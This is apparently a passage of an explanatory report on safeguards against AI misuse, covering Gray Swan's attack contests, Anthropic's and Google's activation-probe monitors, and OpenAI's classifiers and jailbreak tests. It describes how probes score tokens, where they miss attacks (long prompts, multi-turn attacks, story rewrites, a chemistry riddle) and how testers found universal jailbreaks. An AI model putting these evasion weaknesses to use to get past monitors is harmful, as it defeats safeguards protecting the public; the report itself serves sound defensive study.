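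A later Gray Swan contest had a similar outcome. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

### From attacks to training data

Gray Swan uses attacks from Arena to train Cygnal and Shade. Its funding announcement reported more than a million "high-quality" records from the platform, each showing how an attack unfolded, but did not define "high-quality". The 2025 contest produced only about 62,000 successful attacks, so the million records probably include many failures. Failed attacks can still be useful, since a monitor should recognize an attack whether or not it would have worked on the main model.

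Public datasets of attacks typically go out of date as developers train new models to resist them. Arena gives Gray Swan a steady supply of newer attacks, and sponsors help pay for it. The sponsoring labs also get the full data from the 2025 contest, so they can train their own models against the same attacks. Cygnal's advantage would then have to come from records that the labs lack, or from training a model only to spot violations, which Kolter argued works better than using a general-purpose model.

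Gray Swan says on Cygnal's page that over 15,000 people produced its training attacks. That figure is closer to the membership of the company's chat server than to the number of attackers in any one contest. Fredrikson said on the podcast that the server has about 15,000 members and that not all of them enter every competition. The 2025 contest had almost 2,000 participants, and the later one had 464, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

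Gray Swan claims on its front page that Cygnal has the highest block rate, the lowest false positive rate and the lowest latency on the market. It does not say there which competitors it tested, on what traffic or at what threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Both rates also depend on the customer's policies, so a monitor that does best on one company's rules may not do best on another's.

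Outsiders therefore have less evidence about Cygnal than they had about Cygnet. The June 2024 paper reported Cygnet's attack success rates, but Gray Swan's product pages give Cygnal's rankings without the measurements behind them. The customer praise in the funding announcement comes from Snowflake, whose venture arm invested in the round. A business considering Cygnal would learn more by running it in recording mode for a few weeks and counting its mistakes.

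## Anthropic and Google put activation probes on live traffic, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and Google run their own models, so they can read the activations directly, whereas a business that rents a model from another company can give Cygnal only text to check. In January 2026, researchers at both companies published papers about reading activations in live services. Anthropic's system guards Claude and looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google DeepMind's guards Gemini and looks for cyberattacks. Both systems read activations without rerouting them, so they affect the user only if the service blocks an answer because of a high score.

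### Why Anthropic's researchers preferred a monitor

In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic explained why they did not build robustness into the model itself, citing the June 2024 circuit breaker paper as an example of that approach. They expected it to risk side effects on the model's performance, make the defense harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. These are one team's reasons, not company policy, but they would apply to any developer that often updates a large model.

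The team wanted to reduce the cost of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate language models trained on synthetic examples that follow written rules about what Claude may help with. Guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a classifier built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Much of the classifier's computation repeats Sonnet's, since both models have to process the same prompt.

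The researchers trained several detectors that reuse the guarded model's own computation. The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The simplest probe scored the average of the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, because a dangerous passage can be a tiny part of a long prompt. A better probe scored every token, kept a running average in which each new score counted for half, and used the highest value that average reached. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer worked better, roughly matching a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

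Using either the running-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a two-stage system cut computation more than tenfold with no significant loss of detection. The savings are approximate because Anthropic keeps its models' dimensions secret and the researchers used illustrative figures, such as 0.1% of the main model's computation for the probe.

Nobody had attacked these detectors directly. The test included about 2,500 prompts from people who were trying to beat other classifiers on other models. Cunningham and colleagues warned that a probe might do worse than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because it depends on the same model that the attacker is manipulating. The harmfulness probes of June 2024 hadn't been attacked directly either, and the researchers said they would have to be tested against adaptive attackers before any real deployment.

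### How the probe turns activations into a score

The January 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports those tests on an improved probe. Cunningham and colleagues also published the paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

For each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the model and joins them into one long vector, ψ. In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, ψ would have 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, entries. The probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

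z = W·ψ + b

The total z is a logit, a score that the logistic function converts into the probe's estimated probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 2 means 88%. On a fixed set of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 1.4% when the probe used every layer and higher rates when it used fewer.

Single tokens can produce misleading spikes, so during training the probe averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 12 and the 15 around it score −2 each. The average is (12 − 30)/16, or about −1.1, and the probe still rates the passage as harmless. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is 3 and the probability of harm is 95%. The researchers tried several window sizes, and 16 worked about best. In live use the probe keeps a running average instead, because it then stores only one number between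 tokens.

Training is also difficult because each label classifies a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token, starting long before the exchange ends. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for those sentences toward 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position's loss by how suspicious the probe already finds it:

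wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at position t, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers used τ = 1. At that setting, in an exchange with three positions that score −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 98.7% of the weight and the others get 0.7% each.

If the exchange is harmful, the probe classifies it correctly by the end, and the weighted loss is only 0.17. Equal weights would give 2.07, nearly all of it from low scores on the innocent opening. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 2 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 2.10, compared with 0.74 under equal weights. Training therefore puts little penalty on low scores early in a harmful exchange but a heavy one on any confident false alarm. This suits a monitor that can cut off an answer partway through,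 because one false alarm is enough to spoil the conversation.

Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe easier to get past, and removing both weakened it most. With both, the probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers on the fixed set of jailbreaks and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, a drawback for a monitor that looks for dangerous chemistry and biology.

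### Why a probe costs almost nothing to run

The probe uses activations that the model already computes to write its answer, so it adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters has to process the text from scratch, which takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

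A developer can therefore run a probe on every token of every conversation, though the vast majority of conversations are harmless. A separate classifier takes too much compute to run that widely, but it can check the small share of conversations that the probe flags.

### The cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's first classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got around them by scattering a request through harmless material or having Claude disguise its answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but used 50% more computation than the old system.

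Their final system, a cascade, uses the probe to decide when the exchange classifier has to run. The probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes it. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. If it crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

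Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives it −4 (2%). The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%. If the classifier had given it −1 (27%), the final score would be 0.65, or 66%. The paper does not publish the refusal threshold, but with a cutoff of 50% the system would allow the exchange in the first case, because the classifier's score is low enough to outweigh the probe's, and refuse it in the second.

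The probe's score triggers the second check and also counts toward the final score, which improves accuracy because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. Across the jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

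From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have produced about a hundred times as many refusals.

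### What the tests showed

The researchers compared the cascade with its predecessors by paying outsiders up to $35,000 to find jailbreaks. They gave the outsiders eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
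|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The cascade with a probe uses about an eighth as much computation as the cascade without one, and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the paper, estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The first generation of classifiers added 23.7%.

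The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four. But if the probe had made no difference, and attackers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as against the cascade without a probe, that many attempts would have produced 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the rate for the original classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. The attempts also came at an average of nearly two a minute, so many were probably automated or slight variations on each other, which makes them weaker evidence than their number suggests, as in the 2024 contest. The test supports the claim that Anthropic made its monitor use far less compute without obviously weakening it, but it can't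 show that the probe made the monitor stronger.

Anthropic also says that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak, but this holds only under the stricter of two definitions used by Cunningham and colleagues. They first define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and attackers found a vulnerability that worked on at least six of eight. When reporting results, the paper instead requires answers to all eight. It adds that experts outside the bounty program used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe. The paper reports no such effort against the final system.

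Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the first published version of the classifiers. In the newer comparison, separate classifiers refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop 32%. The exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe both refused less often than the final system. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries were presumably requests for help with weapons, so the rate of mistaken refusals should be lower than 0.05%.

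Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output much more easily than its internal representations. The 2025 study had raised the opposite worry. The red-teaming does not settle this, since attackers faced the probe and the classifier together, and the paper doesn't report how often they got past the probe alone. That rate matters because the classifier never receives an exchange that the probe scores as safe.

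### From a shadow test to later Claude models

The paper states that the cascade "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5" but gives no starting date. The shadow test can't establish that the cascade went live, because a shadow test doesn't block anyone. The main text attributes the refusal rates to the month-long shadow test, but an appendix attributes them to the first week after deployment, and Anthropic's summary calls the month "one month of deployment". The cascade was most likely guarding Sonnet 4.5 by January 2026. Anthropic estimates what the system's overhead would be "if applied" to Opus 4, which suggests that it wasn't running on that model.

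Anthropic announced six new cybersecurity probes when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It said the probes would help it "track" misuse and that it might block abuse in real time in the near future. According to Fortune (2026), the probes monitor Claude's internal activity as it writes and flag possible misuse immediately. The probes therefore began as a way to find abusers, and a user whose request triggered one might still have received an answer.

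By June, Anthropic had safeguards that could change which model answered a user's request. It released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, according to the system card (Anthropic, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that when classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A false alarm therefore does much less harm, because a biology student gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. Fable 5's cyber safeguard reportedly uses the Sonnet 4.5 design, with an activation probe followed by a language-model classifier.

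Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September with further restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026). Text classifiers could enforce such restrictions without a probe, so the restrictions alone are not evidence that Anthropic still uses one.

Even a monitor in live use may not cover all of a company's traffic, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal the gap. In May 2025, Anthropic said it would exempt some users from its classifiers' restrictions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers against biological weapons also did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap Anthropic disclosed only later. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges there. It is unclear whether the probe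 cascade was among the missing safeguards, but Anthropic tested and described it during that period.

### Why Google's probes failed on long inputs

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and Google DeepMind's researchers found that probes that did well on short prompts failed at that length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how they dealt with this for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

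They chose hacking because harmful requests are hard to pick out. These requests look much like legitimate security work and somewhat like ordinary programming questions, which are even more common. The probes read activations from a single layer halfway through the model, and only while the model processes the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe reads every layer and keeps reading while the model writes its answer.

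A probe that averages its token scores can miss a harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose the passage has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 0.1, just high enough to flag. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the mean is −0.99, and the probe misses the passage. A linear probe that used the mean missed 99.1% of the attacks the researchers placed in long prompts.

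An attention probe still missed 87.9% of the attacks, even though it learns to give some tokens more weight than others. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 100 harmful tokens would have less than 2% of the total weight even if each had 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. According to the paper's text, attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but its results show the reverse, since the standard attention probe missed most of the attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts.

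An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### New ways to combine token scores

Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a vector y. The probe then scores every token in several ways, called heads, takes the highest score for each head and adds them up:

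score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here vₕ is the learned vector for head h, and j runs over the tokens. In the example above, the highest score is 10 whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million, so adding harmless text doesn't lower it.

Taking the maximum score across tokens has the opposite weakness, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. With MultiMax in both training and use, the probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, too many for it to be useful.

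The probe that the researchers selected for further work is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average:

score = maxₜ [ Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ]

Both sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t, where αⱼ is the weight of token j and vⱼ is its score. A harmful passage's scores are now averaged only with those of its immediate neighbors, but one odd token is less likely to set off an alarm. Anthropic's 16-token averaging has a similar purpose, and the two companies arrived at similar window lengths for different models and kinds of harm.

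The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs. This Google system uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an ordinary attention probe, it generated about 2,500 probes. It independently arrived at taking a maximum, and its final design performed about as well as the researchers' own. Some of its later programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt included a request for something crazy.

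The more live traffic differs from the training data, the more a new probe design helps. On a collection of public datasets where the training and test data were alike, an ordinary attention probe did as well as the one AlphaEvolve designed.

### The cyber-misuse tests

The table gives error rates for four probes, none of them trained on long prompts, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. The first four rows show how often each wrongly flagged harmless prompts, and the next five show how often each missed attacks.

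| | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
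| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

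The new designs worked on long inputs. The selected probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, half the language model's rate, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It was also less likely than Gemini to flag harmless questions about security.

The weighted error is easy to misread as an ordinary error rate. It gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security prompts. The published totals fit this formula:

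weighted error = (50F + 5M + 2H)/57

F, M and H are the average rates for the three kinds of error. For the selected probe they are 1.0%, 16.5% and 9.1%, which give a weighted error of 2.6%. The probe still missed about one attack in six, averaged equally over the five kinds of attack. The heavy weight on ordinary prompts is sensible for a public service, where nearly everyone is harmless and a false alarm rate of 1% would affect many people. It also means that the weighted error measures how well a probe avoids false alarms more than how well it stops attacks.

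The researchers had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1. At that weight, the selected probe's false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the probe missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories and 39% of those spread over several turns. The researchers changed the weight because the probe missed so many attacks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a story. Because the rewriting could make a request harmless, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer from a version of Gemini without safety training. They had first built a more elaborate attacker that learned from its failures over ten rounds, but it did no better than repeating the first round ten times. They conclude that their defensive techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

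Differences between the best probes are too small to rank them. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the best validation score. The new designs beat the older linear and attention probes in nearly all resampled comparisons, but the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's in only 51%. The paper also says in one place that a probe outperformed every language model, but in its results two of the three Gemini models had a lower weighted error than any probe.

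One of the older designs was a linear probe with a running average, taken from Anthropic's 2025 study. It caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. These rates may not apply to Anthropic's live probe, which reads every layer and was trained on far more data with a different loss. The live probe is also meant to detect weapons knowledge, which people discuss innocently much less often than code.

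### Combining the probe with Gemini

Google's researchers also built a cascade, but with two thresholds instead of Anthropic's one. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold are treated as harmless, and those above the upper threshold are treated as attacks. Only prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict replaces the probe's. In Anthropic's system, the probe can't refuse a request without the classifier, and its score still counts after the request goes to the classifier.

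The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. At its best setting, it sent 8% of prompts to Gemini according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. One setting cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini on every prompt and still had a lower error. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

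The probe also worked better with Flash as the second stage than with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at every cost the researchers considered. Pro missed more attacks of every kind, so paying for the more capable model would have made the system less accurate.

### What runs in Gemini

The paper states that these findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini, and elsewhere specifies that the probes screen for cyberattacks. It credits a separate team at Google with adding them to the live service. This direct statement from the developer is enough to establish that Google has used activation probes outside the laboratory.

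The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper does not name the versions of Gemini that have probes or say when Google switched them on. The word "informed" also means the live design may differ from the published ones. Google could be running the selected probe, AlphaEvolve's probe or another design, with or without a follow-up check by a language model. The paper says that a service can respond to a high score with some mitigation, but it does not specify what Gemini does. A flagged user might get a refusal or might only be logged for later review.

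The paper also gives no figures from live use comparable to Anthropic's 5.5% and 0.05%. The false alarm rates in the table come from test sets, which include both anonymized samples of real traffic and deliberately difficult questions. The selected probe's 0.7% rate on ordinary short prompts would mean 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts if Google used the probe alone at that threshold. A second check on uncertain cases would probably lower this rate, but no one outside Google knows by how much on real traffic.

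## What other large developers have disclosed about rerouting and latent adversarial training

OpenAI started reading activations in a live service in July 2026, about six months after researchers at Anthropic and Google described their probes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, describes "activation classifiers" on two of them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which followed in September, describes the same system on a more capable model. Neither card mentions rerouting or latent adversarial training in its discussion of safety training, jailbreaks and real-time safeguards.

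### The disclosures so far

In the table, "stated use" means the developer says a released model has the defense. "Published research only" means the developer's staff have discussed the method in a paper without saying that a product uses it. "No statement found" means the developer doesn't mention the method in the passages where it describes its safety training and safeguards. "Not checked" leaves open whether the developer has disclosed anything.

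| Developer | Method | What the document discloses | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Activation probes | OpenAI monitors GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, but not GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | Stated use |
| OpenAI | Activation probes | OpenAI continues the system on GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Stated use |
| OpenAI | Rerouting, latent adversarial training | Both cards describe training against jailbreaks but name neither method | July and September 2026 | No statement found |
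| Anthropic | Activation probes | Cunningham and colleagues state that a cascade with a probe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2026 | Stated use |
| Anthropic | Rerouting, latent adversarial training | Cunningham and colleagues cite both as related work | January 2026 | Published research only; system cards not checked |
| Google | Activation probes | *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports probes in public versions of Gemini | January 2026 | Stated use |
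| Google | Rerouting, latent adversarial training | – | – | Not checked |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | All three | – | – | Not checked |

Seven of the ten developers are unchecked, so the table can't support a claim that the industry as a whole has passed over rerouting. Its coverage of OpenAI stops at GPT-6 Astra, but the company's *Deployment safety* page lists later cards for GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.1 Terra and other models.

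Anthropic's grade for rerouting is based on one sentence in Cunningham and colleagues' review of related work. It lists "short-circuiting", their name for the June 2024 technique, and latent adversarial training as recent ways to fine-tune a model with a loss computed on its internals. They don't say that Anthropic has tried either method on Claude, and they don't compare either with probes. For future work, they suggest training models to resist attempts to disguise harmful text, but they don't propose a method. Rerouting or latent adversarial training might serve that purpose.

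### OpenAI's two-tier safeguard

To keep its models from helping with biological weapons, OpenAI trains them to refuse and also runs a two-tier monitor, a cascade like Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2025 description in which the first tier was "a fast, topical classifier model" that decided whether content related to biology. The quoted sentence doesn't mention activations.

By July 2026 the same design also covered chemistry and cybersecurity. On GPT-5.6, topical classifiers check whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If any classifier flags it, the message goes to a safety reasoner, a language model that OpenAI trained to match answers against a list of threats. The reasoner blocks answers in the high-risk categories. Sol, the flagship model, and Terra, a cheaper one, have both activation-based topical classifiers and updated versions of the classifiers OpenAI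 used up to GPT-5.5. Luna, the cheapest, has only the updated versions.

OpenAI calls the activation system new and lists it separately from the older classifiers, so the 2025 biology safeguard probably did not read activations.

Sol and Terra also have classifiers that read activations as the model writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The text resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, and the answer ends there if it confirms the harm. OpenAI limits this to higher-risk uses. It trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. It does not disclose which layers the classifiers read or how they combine token scores, although Anthropic's and Google's researchers disclosed these details for their own classifiers.

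Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage screens for a topic, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts. A student's question about viruses would usually go to OpenAI's second tier but might never reach Anthropic's. Screening by topic sends more harmless traffic to the second tier, which uses more compute, but an attacker has to hide the subject to get past it, rather than just sound innocent.

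Attackers do disguise their requests. One example in the Anthropic paper asks how to make hydrochloric acid through a riddle about "winter's breath", "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". A filter that reads only the text may classify this as poetry. The model has to solve the riddle to answer it, so its activations may still represent the chemistry. That would be a good reason to add activations to the first tier, though OpenAI has not given this reason. Disguises can also make a model worse at the task. Two attacks that scattered a request and obscured the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

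OpenAI reports how many dangerous test examples the two tiers caught together on GPT-5.6:

| | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts an example that the monitor caught in either the prompt or the answer, the two checks tend to miss the same examples. If their misses were independent, the overall rates would be 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer adds less than one percentage point. The examples were deliberately difficult, so the monitor may do better on ordinary harmful requests. OpenAI gives no matching false alarm rate and doesn't report results for the activation classifiers separately from the rest of the system.

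OpenAI worries less about a single miss because it expects a serious attack to take many steps. If the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each harmful step, an attacker would get through three in a row only 0.7% of the time. But a single universal jailbreak could get an attacker through every step.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's thinking and see the classifiers' labels as they worked, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Adding activation classifiers therefore did not make the whole system hard to break for skilled testers with this much access.

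### Training GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself, where rerouting or latent adversarial training would be applied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits "new training techniques" but doesn't name them, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

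According to the Astra card, OpenAI trained the model on attacks that other models wrote, including an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In the fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra still refused at high rates. OpenAI had the attackers write these prompts to beat its earlier models, so the comparison with those models favors Astra.

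Training on written attacks is ordinary adversarial training, not latent adversarial training. OpenAI could have used the latent kind as well, since it refers to "techniques" in the plural but describes only this one.

After Astra's safety training, the share of unsafe answers to OpenAI's most severe biology prompts was 0.2%, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless biology prompts that the model refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Rerouting also made Llama-3 give fewer unsafe answers and refuse more harmless prompts, so these results do not show which method OpenAI used.

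### Gray Swan and Zico Kolter

Gray Swan, which helped invent rerouting, counted 11 recent system cards that cite the company, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Forbes gives the same number and names GPT-5 and Claude Mythos among the models. Gray Swan describes its role in the cards as "security evaluator", so the citations don't show that these models use rerouting.

An evaluator only needs to send attacks to a model and count how many succeed. Gray Swan would need the model's parameters to train it with rerouting, unless the developer ran the training itself.

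The Astra card, for example, which came out after Gray Swan made its count, reports results on 1,810 indirect prompt injections that Gray Swan supplied, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same part of the card, OpenAI describes its adversarial training against prompt injections, with GPT-Red as the attacker. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the result reflects the monitors as well as the training.

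If a leading model were built with Gray Swan's defense, the company would have good commercial reasons to advertise it. Its funding announcement mentions no such model, which is weak evidence that none existed at the time, though a confidentiality agreement could also explain the omission.

Kolter's position at OpenAI adds no evidence beyond the system cards about whether the company uses rerouting. According to Forbes, he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee, which oversees major launches. He co-wrote the rerouting paper, so people with authority at OpenAI almost certainly know about the method, though they probably would anyway because the paper is public. A committee can judge whether a model is safe enough to launch without choosing how engineers train it.

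OpenAI was also Gray Swan's first customer, but Forbes reports that OpenAI used the company's technology to test whether attacks could make its o1 models produce violent content and malicious code. These ties matter more for judging Gray Swan's test results. Gray Swan evaluates OpenAI's models, and a Gray Swan co-founder oversees their release, so a test by an organization without these ties would be more independent evidence.

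### What silence can show

How much to infer from a developer's silence depends on how likely the developer would be to disclose the method if it used it. Let p be the probability, before reading any documents, that a developer uses rerouting. Let s be the chance that a developer using it would not mention it. A developer that doesn't use rerouting is assumed never to claim that it does. By Bayes' rule:

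P(use | silence) = s·p / (s·p + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the probability that a developer used rerouting before we account for its silence, is 20%. If nine in ten developers that used rerouting would keep quiet about it, silence lowers the probability only to 18%. If one in ten would, silence lowers it to 2.4%. The 20% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that most of the disagreement should be about s, the share of these developers that would keep quiet.

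There are reasons to think s is high for OpenAI. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it has further defenses against prompt injections and that "they are not all described here". In the GPT-5.6 card, it calls its account of the safeguards a public summary of an internal report that contains details that could help attackers. Astra's training techniques are also unnamed, and they concern the part of the system where rerouting would be.

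OpenAI has disclosed its activation classifiers and named GPT-Red, so it does not keep every defense secret. But its openness about the classifiers is weak evidence of whether it would disclose rerouting. Users can notice the classifiers because an answer may stop partway through, which gives OpenAI an obvious reason to explain them. Users would have nothing so specific to ask about if OpenAI changed the model's training.

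OpenAI gives vetted security professionals less restricted access to Astra, called Daybreak Blue. In one OpenAI test that asks for proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a security flaw is real), Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. If both kinds of access use the same parameters, OpenAI probably did not reroute exploit-writing in general, because that would have disrupted the answers for vetted users too.

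This inference has limits. OpenAI may serve vetted users a separately trained version of Astra. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in another test of advanced hacking. Rerouting or ordinary refusal training could have contributed to that result. The comparison also does not cover biology, where OpenAI could have rerouted a narrower set of answers.

### Reasons for and against rerouting

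Researchers have measured some of the advantages and disadvantages of rerouting. Others are predictions, or inferences from how companies run their services.

| Reason | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| For: it resists attacks that were absent from its training | Zou and colleagues | Measured on two small models |
| For: it still helps when a prompt supplies knowledge that the model lacks | O'Brien and colleagues | Measured on small research models |
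| Against: the model refuses more harmless requests | Zou and colleagues; *X-Boundary* | Measured, with very different results |
| Against: brief retraining undoes it | Che and colleagues | Measured on versions of Llama-3; matters mainly for open-weight models |
| Against: side effects, harder patches and more complicated training | Anthropic researchers in 2025 | Conjecture |
| Against: it can't easily treat vetted users differently | OpenAI's access programs | Conjecture |
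| Against: it doesn't give partial answers | OpenAI's safety training | Conjecture |
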